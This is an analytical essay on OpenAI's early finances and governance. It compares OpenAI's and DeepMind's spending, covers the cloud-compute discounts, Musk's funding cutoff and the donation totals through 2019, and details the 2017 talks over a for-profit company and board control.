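The pairing was generous to OpenAI, because AlphaZero had taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi and beaten the strongest existing programs at all three, while OpenAI's program had not yet mastered the full five-player version of its one game. Brockman also listed eight advances that were popular among specialists, none of which had been made at OpenAI. Two came from DeepMind: a system that learned to play Atari games and WaveNet, which generated realistic speech. Brockman noted that the people behind three others had since joined OpenAI, including Sutskever, who had helped to create AlexNet as a graduate student. These hires are good evidence that OpenAI had recruited well, but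 little evidence of what the laboratory had produced in its first two years.

DeepMind's record over the period was stronger and broader than OpenAI's. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and a year later AlphaGo Zero surpassed the original AlphaGo without studying any human games. In December 2018 DeepMind's AlphaFold came first in an international contest to predict protein shapes. In 2019 its AlphaStar reached the top tier of players in the strategy game StarCraft II. Business Insider reported that DeepMind also helped Google cool its data centers more cheaply.

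Brockman's claim that OpenAI was level with DeepMind was too favorable in January 2018. By the spring of 2019, OpenAI had beaten the world champion team at five-player Dota 2 and announced GPT-2. The claim was then roughly right in games, and OpenAI was arguably ahead in language, but it had nothing like AlphaFold in science.

### What DeepMind spent

Karpathy's second measure was DeepMind's spending. He told Musk that its operating expenses had been around $250 million in 2016, not counting compute, and might have reached $500 million a year by early 2018. DeepMind files annual accounts in Britain, so readers can check his figures.

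Adding DeepMind's revenue to its loss gives its approximate total costs, because the loss is the amount by which costs exceeded revenue. The table uses figures from press reports of the accounts, converted at the exchange rates in those reports. OpenAI's expenses come from the tax returns published by Civic Intelligence.

| Year | DeepMind: staff costs | DeepMind: approximate total costs | OpenAI: total expenses | DeepMind's total as a multiple of OpenAI's |
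|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | £105 million | £167 million ($220 million) | $11.2 million | 20 |
| 2017 | £200 million | £336 million ($440 million) | $28.7 million | 15 |
| 2018 | £398 million | £573 million ($700 million) | $51.5 million | 14 |
| 2019 | £468 million | More than £477 million ($649 million), the loss alone | Not comparable | |

(OpenAI's nonprofit reported only $3.3 million in expenses for 2019, the year in which OpenAI created its capped-profit arm. The nonprofit's return no longer describes the whole laboratory.)

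Karpathy's figure for 2016 was a little too high, and half a billion was a fair guess for early 2018, but he was less accurate about compute. In 2016 DeepMind paid a "management service fee" of £41.1 million, which covered real estate and the running of its computer systems, according to Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research*, so the accounts include some computing costs. It is unclear how much of the fee went on computers, or whether Google charged DeepMind anything close to a market price for Brain's chips.

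DeepMind spent about 20 times as much as OpenAI in 2016 and about 14 times as much in 2018. But over the same two years, the difference in dollars tripled, from about $210 million to $650 million. If a breakthrough needs a machine of a certain size, the difference in dollars matters more than the ratio, and OpenAI was falling further behind.

DeepMind spent most of its money on people, however. Its staff costs in 2018 were £398 million, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million*, or about 70 percent of its total spending. eFinancialCareers said the wage bill was "basically doubling every year". OpenAI spent most of its 2018 budget on cloud computing and only about $15 million on staff, roughly a thirtieth of DeepMind's figure. The gap is therefore best documented in pay and headcount, whereas the keeping-pace argument was about compute.

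By 2019 DeepMind had about 1,000 employees, as The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m* reported, and its staff costs were about $640,000 per employee. OpenAI had spent about $290,000 for each person it employed in mid-2017. Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI was losing people, "but pretty much only on comp". He had anticipated this in February 2016, when he was trying to recruit Ian Goodfellow, the inventor of a widely used method for generating images. Google was paying Goodfellow $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock each year, while OpenAI was offering its founding team $275,000 and a small share of Y Combinator's startups. Goodfellow joined OpenAI but was back at Google by January 2018.

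### DeepMind's dependence on Google

DeepMind had also needed outside capital some years earlier. Demis Hassabis, who founded it in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg, first raised $2.3 million from the investor Peter Thiel for nearly half the company. Musk put in $5 million, and a round in 2013 brought $25 million. Hassabis grew tired of repeatedly proving DeepMind's worth to investors, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *DeepMind往事* (2026). In 2014 he sold the company to Google for $650 million in return for computing power and a promise that DeepMind could run itself. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) describes the benefit as a parent company that "prints cash", which OpenAI still lacks.

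DeepMind gave up its independence in exchange for this. All of its revenue in 2016 came from work for other parts of Alphabet, Google's parent company. By the end of 2018 it had debts of £1.04 billion due within a year, including £883 million owed to Alphabet, according to City AM's *Google-owned AI firm Deepmind suffers ballooning losses as debt mounts*. Alphabet also owned DeepMind, and another Alphabet group controlled many of its chips.

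For years, DeepMind's founders negotiated with Google for a separate legal structure that would give them more independence. One of their ideas was a form that nonprofits use. They argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. Google ended the talks in 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported that year. OpenAI's founders had made much the same argument for starting a nonprofit. DeepMind's founders were still seeking independence while OpenAI's were looking for a company's money, and neither group found funding on that scale without an owner or investors.

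DeepMind's leaders disagreed with Google about who should control AGI and competed with Google's own researchers for hardware. This weakens one part of OpenAI's case, because its founders, when they imagined DeepMind winning, tended to treat it and Google as a single opponent with shared aims and one budget. But Google won the argument over control, so Altman and Musk were right about where the power would end up.

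### Whether DeepMind was racing OpenAI

OpenAI's founders were sure that DeepMind meant to crush them. On 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI announced its existence, Altman wrote to Musk that he had "just got word" that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day. He also said DeepMind's people had been cornering recruits at a conference, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two years later, Brockman told Musk that Hassabis had created the Partnership on AI, an industry body for responsible AI, "to steal OpenAI's thunder". Both claims about DeepMind come from a competitor, and Altman was passing on a rumor.

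Hassabis did resent OpenAI, though for a different reason. He hoped to manage the dangers of AGI by gathering the best researchers in one team, an idea sometimes compared to the Manhattan Project. A second serious laboratory ruined that plan. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis for a biography, writes that to people who shared this vision OpenAI's founding "represented the Fall". In the passage quoted in *Book review*, an online essay about the biography, Mallaby adds that Hassabis was angry with Musk and with Reid Hoffman, another early backer of OpenAI. DeepMind had invited both men to a safety board meeting at SpaceX, where they heard its plans before helping to start a rival.

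Altman had used the same comparison when he first proposed the laboratory to Musk. Each side wanted a single project run by responsible people, and each thought it should be the one to run it. Musk described Hassabis's outlook as a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". From Hassabis's point of view, OpenAI had started the race its founders said they feared.

Despite its resentment, DeepMind does not seem to have planned its research around OpenAI in these years. Its leaders never saw large language models as the one path to AGI, and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 left them "blindsided", according to the published description of Mallaby's biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026). If they had been watching OpenAI as closely as OpenAI watched them, GPT-2 and GPT-3 would have given them more than three years' warning. The description was written to sell the book, and Mallaby's main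 subject had good reason to present himself as a scientist rather than a competitor. But DeepMind's projects support the same conclusion, since between 2016 and 2019 it spread its money over games, proteins, speech and health.

### Did fewer resources mean irrelevance?

Google had more money than a donor-funded laboratory could match. Karpathy pointed out that Alphabet had earned about $20 billion in 2016, so even half a billion a year for DeepMind was "fairly cheap". Google Brain also had an advantage in chips, if Sutskever's estimate was anywhere near correct. In 2019, Microsoft executives worried about how far they were behind Google. There is much weaker evidence that DeepMind itself had an overwhelming lead in chips.

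Musk went further and said that everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance". That would follow only if Google not only had the resources but also spent them on the right idea before anyone else. It failed to do this with the transformer, which its own researchers had invented. OpenAI used the design for its first GPT model in 2018 and then for GPT-2, on a budget about a fourteenth the size of DeepMind's. With language models, OpenAI copied Google's idea and ran it at a larger scale, which is what Karpathy had warned Google would do with OpenAI's ideas.

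In December 2018 Musk put OpenAI's chance of staying relevant at zero "without a dramatic change in execution and resources". OpenAI announced its capped-profit arm within three months, so his prediction about an unchanged laboratory was never tested. GPT-3 and ChatGPT are weaker evidence against it than they seem, because they came after OpenAI had taken Microsoft's money. But the record up to early 2019 shows that OpenAI was still relevant when he made the prediction.

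Google also had the money to recover from its mistake. In 2023 it merged Brain with DeepMind under Hassabis, who moved researchers onto shared code and gave them defined goals. Within two and a half years, Google's Gemini models had outranked OpenAI's on benchmarks, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026). A laboratory funded by donations could hardly have caught up after missing the most important development in its field for several years.

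## What donations and discounted cloud computing could pay for

In its first years OpenAI bought computing for its research at a fraction of the list price, so its donors had to cover only part of the full price. The third step of the keeping-pace argument is that charity could not supply enough compute, and charity here therefore includes both cash from donors and discounts from cloud companies.

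### Amazon and Microsoft compete for a nonprofit

Amazon's cloud business was among the donors OpenAI named at its launch in December 2015. It let OpenAI use $50 million of computing for $10 million, according to a Microsoft slide deck that GeekWire found among the exhibits in Musk's lawsuit. Nadella noticed the arrangement within hours of the launch and asked his staff, "Did we get called to participate?"

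OpenAI's contract with Amazon came up for renewal in September 2016, and Microsoft wanted OpenAI as a customer for Azure, its cloud service. According to the slide deck, from that August, Microsoft would gain a reputation for "thought leadership" in AI, a "halo effect" for its new GPU service and an introduction to developers and startups. Altman told Musk late that month that he had negotiated a "$50 million compute donation" from Microsoft over three years. He complained that Amazon had become difficult about its terms, especially on marketing, and that its service wasn't very good technically.

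Under the terms Altman forwarded on 16 September, OpenAI would pay $10 million for computing valued at $60 million, try out three Microsoft products and "evangelize" Azure to other researchers. Musk replied that this made him feel "nauseous". He wanted Microsoft to donate spare computing time without a contract, so that either side could walk away. Altman answered that Microsoft had already agreed to drop the promotional clause, but that OpenAI's staff wanted to be certain the machines would be available. Four days later Musk's aide Sam Teller reported that Microsoft would go ahead "for a full $50m", with no promotion required and either side free to end the deal at any time. Musk agreed, provided Microsoft did not use the deal in its advertising.

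The two figures probably describe the same deal. Computing worth $60 million, minus the $10 million that OpenAI paid, leaves a gift of $50 million, the number Altman had used in August. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* also gives the terms as $10 million for $60 million. Microsoft may instead have cut the total to $50 million when it gave up the promotion. OpenAI paid a sixth of the list price in the first case and a fifth in the second.

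With discounts this deep, OpenAI's cloud bills understate how much computing it used. At a sixth of the list price, $5 million would have bought computing worth $30 million at list price. Brockman may have arrived at his figure for 2017 this way.

### The request for $300 million

In June 2017 Musk called Nadella to ask for 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia GPUs, which OpenAI wanted for training its Dota 2 program. The servers would have held at least twice as many GPUs as Sutskever requested for the whole laboratory a month later. Nadella promised to raise the request with his cloud team, and Musk told his colleagues there was "a good chance they will do it".

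Altman followed up in August, after the program had beaten top professionals in one-on-one games and Nadella had sent congratulations. He proposed a joint team for the five-player version. The project would need "probably something like $300M at Azure list prices", and OpenAI could pay for "some of it but not that much", he wrote in emails quoted in PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all in on OpenAI now*. At the 2016 discount, OpenAI would have paid $50 million and Microsoft would have given up $250 million. That $50 million would have used up everything donors gave in 2018.

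Microsoft's executives had noticed how fast OpenAI was using up its first allotment. Jason Zander, who ran Azure, told Nadella that the cost made the new request a "non-starter". He thought Musk's and Altman's fame would help Azure, but he would not "take a complete bath" for it. He calculated that the deal would have to bring in more than $500 million of extra revenue to make sense, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure*.

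Altman then proposed a different deal, in which OpenAI would work with Microsoft's Xbox division on gaming and share its technology and intellectual property, and Microsoft would sponsor more of the Dota research. The Xbox division was open to working together but not to paying for the research. By January 2018 Brett Tanzer, the executive who dealt with OpenAI, had told Altman he was struggling to find anyone at Microsoft to back a bigger deal.

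The executives who discussed the request that month were unimpressed. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI about a year earlier and seen no "immediate breakthrough in AGI". Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". He worried that OpenAI would leave for Amazon and disparage Azure, but he doubted that its goodwill was worth the price. Microsoft took the request no further.

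This is the clearest case of OpenAI reaching a limit, because it asked Microsoft for a definite amount and Microsoft refused. Microsoft had treated the 2016 discount as a marketing expense, and the publicity would not be worth $250 million to it.

But Microsoft's refusal doesn't show that OpenAI needed shareholders. Altman had offered technology to Microsoft, and a nonprofit can license technology without selling equity. Microsoft turned the offer down because its executives saw little use for a program that played Dota. They changed their minds in 2019 largely because OpenAI had moved on to language models. A for-profit OpenAI with the same research to show in January 2018 might also have been turned down.

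### Renting from Google

GeekWire reports that after Microsoft declined, OpenAI contracted with Google for the Dota project. OpenAI's most prominent research, which its leaders cited as proof that they could keep up with DeepMind, therefore ran on computers belonging to DeepMind's owner. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that he was working on a move from Google to Microsoft, but in the published email he gave no reason for the move and mentioned no worry about depending on a rival.

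Google could have threatened OpenAI by outspending it or by denying it access to scarce chips that Google controlled. The Dota contract is good evidence against the second danger, at least in 2018. Google's cloud business wanted customers, as Amazon's and Microsoft's did, and it sold computing even to a rival laboratory. OpenAI had three large suppliers to choose from, but it lacked money.

The Dota project also needed less money than Altman had told Nadella. OpenAI's cloud bill for all its projects in 2018 was $30.6 million, about a tenth of the $300 million he had estimated for Dota alone. By spring 2019, its five-player program had beaten the world champions. The cost comparison is inexact because Altman was quoting list prices, perhaps for several years of work, and Google may have given OpenAI a large discount of its own. But asking a donor to make up the difference in August 2017 would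 have meant asking for far more than the project ended up costing OpenAI.

Renting had its own limit, since Google could keep its best chips for its own researchers. This mattered less to a laboratory running a few hundred GPUs and many ordinary processors than it would have to one trying to build the largest models in the world.

### Musk suspends his payments

Musk had been giving OpenAI $5 million a quarter. On 20 September 2017, when talks over a for-profit company broke down, he told the other founders that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay". Otherwise, he wrote, he was "just being a fool" who was paying for them to create a startup. According to The Mendocino Voice, Altman testified that Musk cut off the money after he did not get his way, and that this left OpenAI with very little time before it ran out of money.

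The nonprofit's accounts support what Altman said about how long its money would last. At the end of 2017 it had $6.8 million in cash and savings, less than three months' spending at that year's rate, according to the balance sheet published by Civic Intelligence. It also owed $3 million to one or more of its own officers or directors. Its 2016 application for tax-exempt status had listed a $10 million loan from Altman, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

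A donor pledged $20 million in 2017 and paid it in 2018, according to OpenAI's *Schedule O*, an attachment to its 2018 tax return. That was as much as Musk gave in a year. Together with the cash in hand, it would have covered about six months of spending at the 2018 rate.

Musk kept paying the rent on OpenAI's offices until 2020, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Courthouse News reported that he stopped because he no longer trusted Altman. TechCentral.ie reported that his contributions from 2016 to 2020 totaled $38 million. But his departure from the board in February 2018 hurt OpenAI's standing with others. Altman told jurors that it raised questions about how the laboratory would fund itself and what Musk, now a competitor, would do next.

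At $5 million a quarter, Musk would have supplied about 60 percent of the $33.2 million that OpenAI received in 2017. A laboratory that relies on one person for more than half its income is in trouble if it falls out with that person, however much other philanthropic money is available. The crisis of late 2017 therefore gave OpenAI a good reason to look for more donors, but it isn't strong evidence that there were none to find.

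### What other donors might have given

Two days after Musk suspended his payments, Zilis sent him a summary of a conversation with Altman. Brockman and Sutskever thought OpenAI could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations "if there is a definitive effort". Altman saw a definite path to tens of millions but was unsure about more than that.

All three had a reason to sound hopeful, because they wanted Musk to start funding them again and had just told him that they were willing to remain a nonprofit. Altman's lower estimate is the more believable of the two, since he had the most experience of raising money and a low estimate did nothing to help win Musk back.

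Altman also mentioned Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2017 the foundation had promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky had joined OpenAI's board. According to Zilis's summary, the for-profit plan had "irked" Karnofsky, who had "potentially offered" more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit but had not firmly committed. Altman "threw out" $100 million as the amount.

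The $100 million was therefore Altman's guess about a gift that Karnofsky had not promised, and Zilis passed that guess on to Musk. Nothing published shows whether Karnofsky named a figure or whether OpenAI's leaders pursued the offer. They had reason to pursue it, because a gift of that size would have covered almost two years of spending at the 2018 rate, or the whole cost of the data center that Brockman and Sutskever had told Zilis they needed.

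Musk had also tried to bring in other donors. According to Brockman, in July 2017 Musk planned to ask someone, whose name OpenAI has redacted, for a donation at Sun Valley, the annual gathering of media and technology executives in Idaho. As late as 31 January 2018, when Musk wrote that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google, one of his two suggested remedies was a major expansion paid for by "a major increase in funds donated".

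Brockman answered that evening that the possible backers he and Sutskever had talked to had "appetite for donations" and "very large appetite for investments". In other words, the same people would put in more if they could expect a return. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, for example, had backed OpenAI as a charity, and by April 2018 Altman expected the first round of investment to be "largely Reid money", according to another of Zilis's updates.

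Brockman's remark is the best evidence in the emails for the third step of the argument, because the recipient could have checked it and Brockman still wanted OpenAI to "try our best to remain a non-profit". But he was describing which kind of money was easier to get, and did not give any amounts or write that donors had turned him down.

The plans for a for-profit probably also made donations harder to raise. Musk stopped paying because he thought he was financing someone else's startup, and Karnofsky seems to have made his larger gift conditional on OpenAI remaining a charity. Anyone else who heard about the talks had a reason to wait, since few people will donate to an organization that may soon sell them shares. A laboratory firmly committed to staying a nonprofit could therefore probably have raised more than OpenAI did after the summer of 2017.

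### Attempts to get government money

Apart from investors, only governments had enough money to pay for AGI on the scale the founders had in mind. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarizes reporting by The New Yorker that Altman met American intelligence officials in 2017 and told them China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project". He urged them to give OpenAI billions of dollars to keep pace. The intelligence agencies found no evidence of a Chinese project, and one official called Altman's account a "sales pitch".

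If the report is accurate, Altman was making the keeping-pace argument with China in place of Google. The founders did take China seriously in private. In July 2017 Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a news article about Beijing's plans for AI, and Brockman replied with the three-stage plan that ended in a "government project". But worrying about China's ambitions is very different from telling officials that a secret program already exists.

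According to The New Yorker, Brockman had also suggested that OpenAI take advantage of the rivalry between governments, among them China's and Russia's, and possibly get them to bid against each other. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and now at its competitor Anthropic, described the plan as "a prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding". OpenAI calls this account of the talks "ridiculous" and says that people only "batted around" ideas at a high level, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*.

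None of this seems to have produced any money. OpenAI's 2018 tax return lists no government grants. But the approach to intelligence officials suggests that Altman, at least, thought in 2017 that investors were not the only possible source of billions.

### What came in by 2019

The nonprofit's tax returns, which ProPublica's *Openai Inc* collects, give its income from donations for each year.

| Year | Donations received | Expenses | Net assets at year-end |
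|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | $2.6 million |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | $7.1 million |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | $2.2 million |
| 2019 | $33.6 million | $3.3 million (nonprofit only) | $30.8 million |
| Total | $130.5 million | | |

Another $2.7 million arrived in 2020, bringing the total to $133.2 million. This is close to the total of about $135 million that OpenAI has reported. The totals do not appear to include the cloud discounts. The 2018 return itemizes non-cash gifts, and the only large one was $5 million in publicly traded shares.

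Donors paid for everything OpenAI did through the end of 2018. They gave $96.9 million over three years, and OpenAI spent $91.5 million.

The trend in 2018 was worse than the table suggests, because the $49.9 million includes the $20 million pledged in 2017. OpenAI's audited accounts count the pledge in the year it was made. On that basis, donors committed about $53 million in 2017 and $30 million in 2018, a drop of more than 40 percent, while expenses rose by 80 percent. The loss of Musk's quarterly payments accounts for much of the drop.

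Altman testified that he and Brockman raised about $50 million from charitable backers after Musk stopped paying, and that this was not nearly enough. He may have been referring to the 2018 total, in which case two-fifths of it was money promised in 2017.

### Had OpenAI run out of donors?

OpenAI had nearly run out of donated money by the end of 2018. Its net assets were $2.2 million, enough for about two weeks of spending. It held $18.9 million in cash, but it also had $15.3 million of deferred revenue, which is money an organization has received but cannot yet count as income. Without new funds, OpenAI would have had to cut back sharply in 2019.

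It is much less clear that donors had reached their limit. Brockman and Sutskever's estimate of hundreds of millions depended on a definitive effort, and OpenAI's 2018 return reports no spending on fundraising. Altman and Brockman did ask people for money themselves, and the return did not have to count their time. But OpenAI does not seem to have run the kind of campaign a university or hospital would before concluding that its donors had nothing more to give. Donors still gave $33.6 million in 2019, the year OpenAI began to take investments.

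In March 2019 Altman sent Musk a draft of the announcement of OpenAI's new structure. The draft stated that OpenAI would need "many billions of dollars" and that "We haven't been able to raise that much money as a nonprofit." This was literally true, but it suggests that OpenAI had tried. The emails and testimony made public so far contain no request to private donors for even a billion dollars. In October OpenAI's leaders looked ahead again in an interview that Fortune headlined *OpenAI will need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised* (2019).

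Musk's lawyer Steven Molo pressed Altman on this at the trial, asking, "You know that Stanford raised $3 billion, right?" Altman replied that he did not believe he could get $200 billion into a nonprofit through philanthropy. Neither comparison helps much. Stanford has a long history and many grateful graduates, while OpenAI had a few dozen researchers and an unproven goal. Altman's $200 billion referred to the current value of the nonprofit's stake in the company, not what the laboratory needed to spend in 2019.

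The forecast was still reasonable for sums in the billions. In four years, with Musk's help and a famous cause, OpenAI had raised $130.5 million. Musk wrote in a December 2018 email that even several hundred million would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it" (also quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business*, 2024). Even the most optimistic estimate anyone at OpenAI had made of what donors would give was less than Musk said it needed.

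A slower schedule was possible, though. If Karnofsky had given $100 million at the start of 2019, other donors had given what they actually gave that year, and OpenAI's spending had kept growing by 80 percent a year, the laboratory would have spent about $93 million in 2019. It would have run out of money around the spring of 2020, shortly before it published GPT-3. It would then have had to ask donors or investors for several times as much, but with a far better language model to show them.

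## The 2017 negotiations over a for-profit company

OpenAI's leaders started planning a for-profit company in July 2017, before they had tested how much donors would give toward a project costing billions. Over the next ten weeks, they and Musk agreed that OpenAI needed investors, and they also agreed on the company's legal form and name. They never agreed on who would control it, and on 20 September Musk broke off the talks.

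### From a doubt to a plan

On 13 July, the day after Sutskever sent his cost estimate, the conversation with Musk about merging with Cerebras "turned into talking about structure", Brockman texted Zilis that night. He wrote that he and Sutskever shared Musk's doubt about staying a nonprofit "for a number of reasons", which he did not list. Nobody had decided anything yet, and Musk was still planning to ask for a donation.

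A week later, on 20 July, Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman an update, reproduced in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, that listed "Designing the for-profit structure" among the next jobs. Altman is not a named recipient of any of the published July emails on the subject, although Musk later credited him with suggesting a B-corp.

Early the next morning, Musk forwarded a New York Times article about Beijing's plan to match American AI by 2020 and lead the world by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, calling the plan "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman replied "100% agreed" and sent his three-stage plan, which included a for-profit starting in 2018 and a government project as the final stage.

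Musk worried about theft, but it is hard to see why a company would be safer from Chinese spies than a charity. The government project would have been a more natural response to that worry. Brockman and Sutskever already wanted a for-profit, and they had another argument for it after the news from China.

On the evening of 11 August, after the Dota 2 win, Musk wrote that it was time for "the next step" and called the win "the triggering event". The published part of the message does not mention a for-profit. According to The News International's *Musk vs OpenAI*, Brockman testified at the 2026 trial that Musk had said earlier that a major public achievement would mean it was "time to create a for-profit". Musk asked for a meeting or a call the next afternoon, and six weeks of bargaining followed.

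### Seven open questions

On the last weekend of August, Brockman and Sutskever talked through their doubts with Zilis. She condensed them into seven questions and emailed them to Musk just after midnight on Monday the 28th. Only the last question was about capital. The working figure for a first raise seems to have been $100 million. Brockman and Sutskever wanted much more, because they thought the data center they needed would cost $100 million by itself. Zilis guessed that $200 million to $1 billion would satisfy them. Even $200 million was almost four times what OpenAI spent in 2018, so the founders were arguing about how large the first installment should be.

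Five of the other questions were about Musk's control and the time he would give in return. His partners did not object to his starting out in charge. They could accept less control for less time or more control for more time, but "not less time / more control". Zilis thought they would agree to "near full control" if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company and a broader group could overrule him in extreme cases.

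They insisted that Musk's control be temporary. Zilis described "*the* non-negotiable" as an ironclad agreement that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. Power would have to be spread after the first two or three years, whatever happened to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Under an agreement signed in 2017, Musk's control would have ended in 2019 or 2020. That timing fits Sutskever's July forecast, which put the first real chance of AGI in 2021.

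Musk replied seven minutes later, "This is very annoying," and asked Zilis to encourage his partners to go and start a company. The talks continued, but from that night Musk had their main condition in writing, which is relevant to his later complaint that they raised it too late.

### Shares and the post of chief executive

The remaining question was how to divide the shares. Brockman was inclined to split them equally, and Zilis told Musk that she disagreed with an equal split. At a meeting that August, Musk's partners proposed equal shares to him. Brockman testified that Musk said "I decline", "stormed around the table", grabbed a painting of a Tesla that Sutskever had brought as a gift and walked out. Brockman told the jury he had thought Musk was going to hit him.

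*How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports that Musk had just given each of his co-founders a Tesla Model 3. Brockman saw the cars as an attempt to win their favor while Musk and Altman were competing for support.

Altman testified that Musk had at first suggested 90 percent for himself and then came down, though "it always was a majority", as Arab News' *Musk ‘wanted 90 percent’ of OpenAI, Altman tells feisty tech titan trial* reported. Altman was recalling the 90 percent nearly nine years later. There is better evidence for the lower figure, because Zilis and Brockman discussed it by text on 4 September 2017. One of them wrote that Musk "sounded fairly non-negotiable on his equity being between 50-60". (OpenAI attributes the message to Zilis and the email compilation to Brockman.)

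Brockman and Sutskever also made concessions. Before the talks ended, they proposed a bare majority for Musk and 11 percent for each of themselves, according to Local News Matters. That would have left about 27 percent for Altman, the staff and anyone else. Musk wanted 50 to 60 percent, so he and two of his three partners had almost agreed on equity.

Musk told the jury he had wanted a majority to make sure the company went in the right direction, and because he was "providing the vast majority of the capital", according to *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s court battle*. OpenAI says he gave two other reasons in 2017, neither related to catching up with Google: he wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars, and he had been burned before by not having full control.

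Musk also wanted to be chief executive. At the trial he remembered talk of making himself and Altman co-chairs, but when asked who would be chief executive he said, "I don't recall." However, in September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman wrote to remind him that he had said he needed the title so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he had said he hated being a chief executive. They also asked Altman why he wanted the post, writing that his reasons kept changing.

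### Four seats out of seven

In an ordinary company, whoever holds more than half of the voting shares can usually choose the whole board. The founders were discussing a different system, in which fixed groups would each fill a set number of seats. Under the plan in the 4 September texts, Musk would always have three seats or a quarter of the board, whichever was more. When one of the two correspondents asked what power the shares would then carry, the other replied that the real question was when, if ever, the company would change to a "traditional board". After such a change, a majority shareholder could presumably pick every director.

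Musk sent Sutskever a revised plan on 13 September. Holders of common stock, the ordinary shares that founders and staff usually own, would elect three directors, in practice Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. The investors in the first round would appoint "four (not three)". Musk expected to supply most of the money in that round, so those four seats would be his. The fourth seat would let him win every vote without the support of any of his partners. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly".

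It would change because the board would grow. Each new lead investor or ally would probably get a seat, and independent directors would join too. Musk was aiming for 12 directors, or more likely 16 if the board "really ends up deciding the fate of the world". The table is based on the assumptions that he kept four seats throughout and that a simple majority decided ordinary matters.

| Directors | Musk's share of votes | Everyone else | Result if everyone else opposed him |
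|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57% | 3 | He wins |
| 8 | 50% | 4 | A tie, so he can block any decision |
| 9 | 44% | 5 | He loses |
| 12 | 33% | 8 | He loses |
| 16 | 25% | 12 | He loses |

On a board of sixteen, Musk and his three partners would together have seven votes, two short of a majority. He accepted this, writing that if everyone else they had invited to join the board was against them, "we should probably lose". He called 25 percent of the votes his own "min comfort level".

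The difficulty lies in expanding the board from seven directors to nine. Musk proposed that all but one of the existing directors would have to agree to add or remove a director. With seven directors, that meant six votes. His partners had three, so they would need at least three of his four appointees to vote for a change that weakened him, and at least three again to add the ninth director. If Musk changed his mind, he could keep the board at seven and go on winning every vote.

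The rule also protected Musk's partners, because any two of them could stop him from filling the board with friends. But since either side could block new members, the board might have stayed as it was at the start, when Musk would have had the majority. He gave no date by which it had to grow.

Musk's stake was more likely to shrink. A 60 percent stake falls below half once new investors own more than a sixth of the company, and OpenAI could hardly have raised billions without selling at least that much. The company's need for capital therefore supports Musk's claim that his majority would be temporary. But the board normally decides when a company issues shares and who may buy them, and Musk would have controlled the board. He could also have bought new shares himself.

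### Why his partners doubted him

According to Bloomberg Government, Altman told jurors that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so. The documents from 2017 are consistent with this. Zilis relayed the request for an ironclad agreement in August, and two weeks later Musk sent a target size for the board and an assurance that things would change quickly.

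Altman also described a "particularly hair-raising moment" when the others asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died. Altman said Musk replied that he hadn't thought about it much, but that perhaps control should pass to his children. OpenAI had published a similar account in January 2026. Both accounts come from OpenAI's side of the dispute.

Musk had invited his partners to check references with people who had worked closely with him. According to OpenAI, one of these people said that his Mars plans had begun as philanthropy and grown into a business, and that he tended to vilify people who quit his companies. That tendency would have worried anyone relying on the threat of resignation, which Musk had told Brockman and Sutskever was their greatest power.

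These doubts were weaker at first. On the September call about a B-corp, Musk and Sutskever agreed to keep the OpenAI name for the new company. Musk said he was "pretty excited about doing this with you" and promised to work out the details the next day. He ended his board proposal by praising the quality of the discussion.

By 15 September, a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. was registered in Delaware. OpenAI (2025) states in its court filing against Musk that he had told Jared Birchall, his personal wealth manager, to set it up. OpenAI compares the name to SpaceX's full name, Space Exploration Technologies. The registration is strong evidence that Musk wanted a for-profit OpenAI and expected to have one soon. OpenAI concedes that the others "came close" to accepting his terms, but the registration is no evidence that they had done so.

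### The letter of 20 September

On 19 September, Brockman and Sutskever were about to make what they called their "final commitment", but stopped. The next afternoon, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman a letter from himself and Brockman with the subject line "Honest Thoughts".

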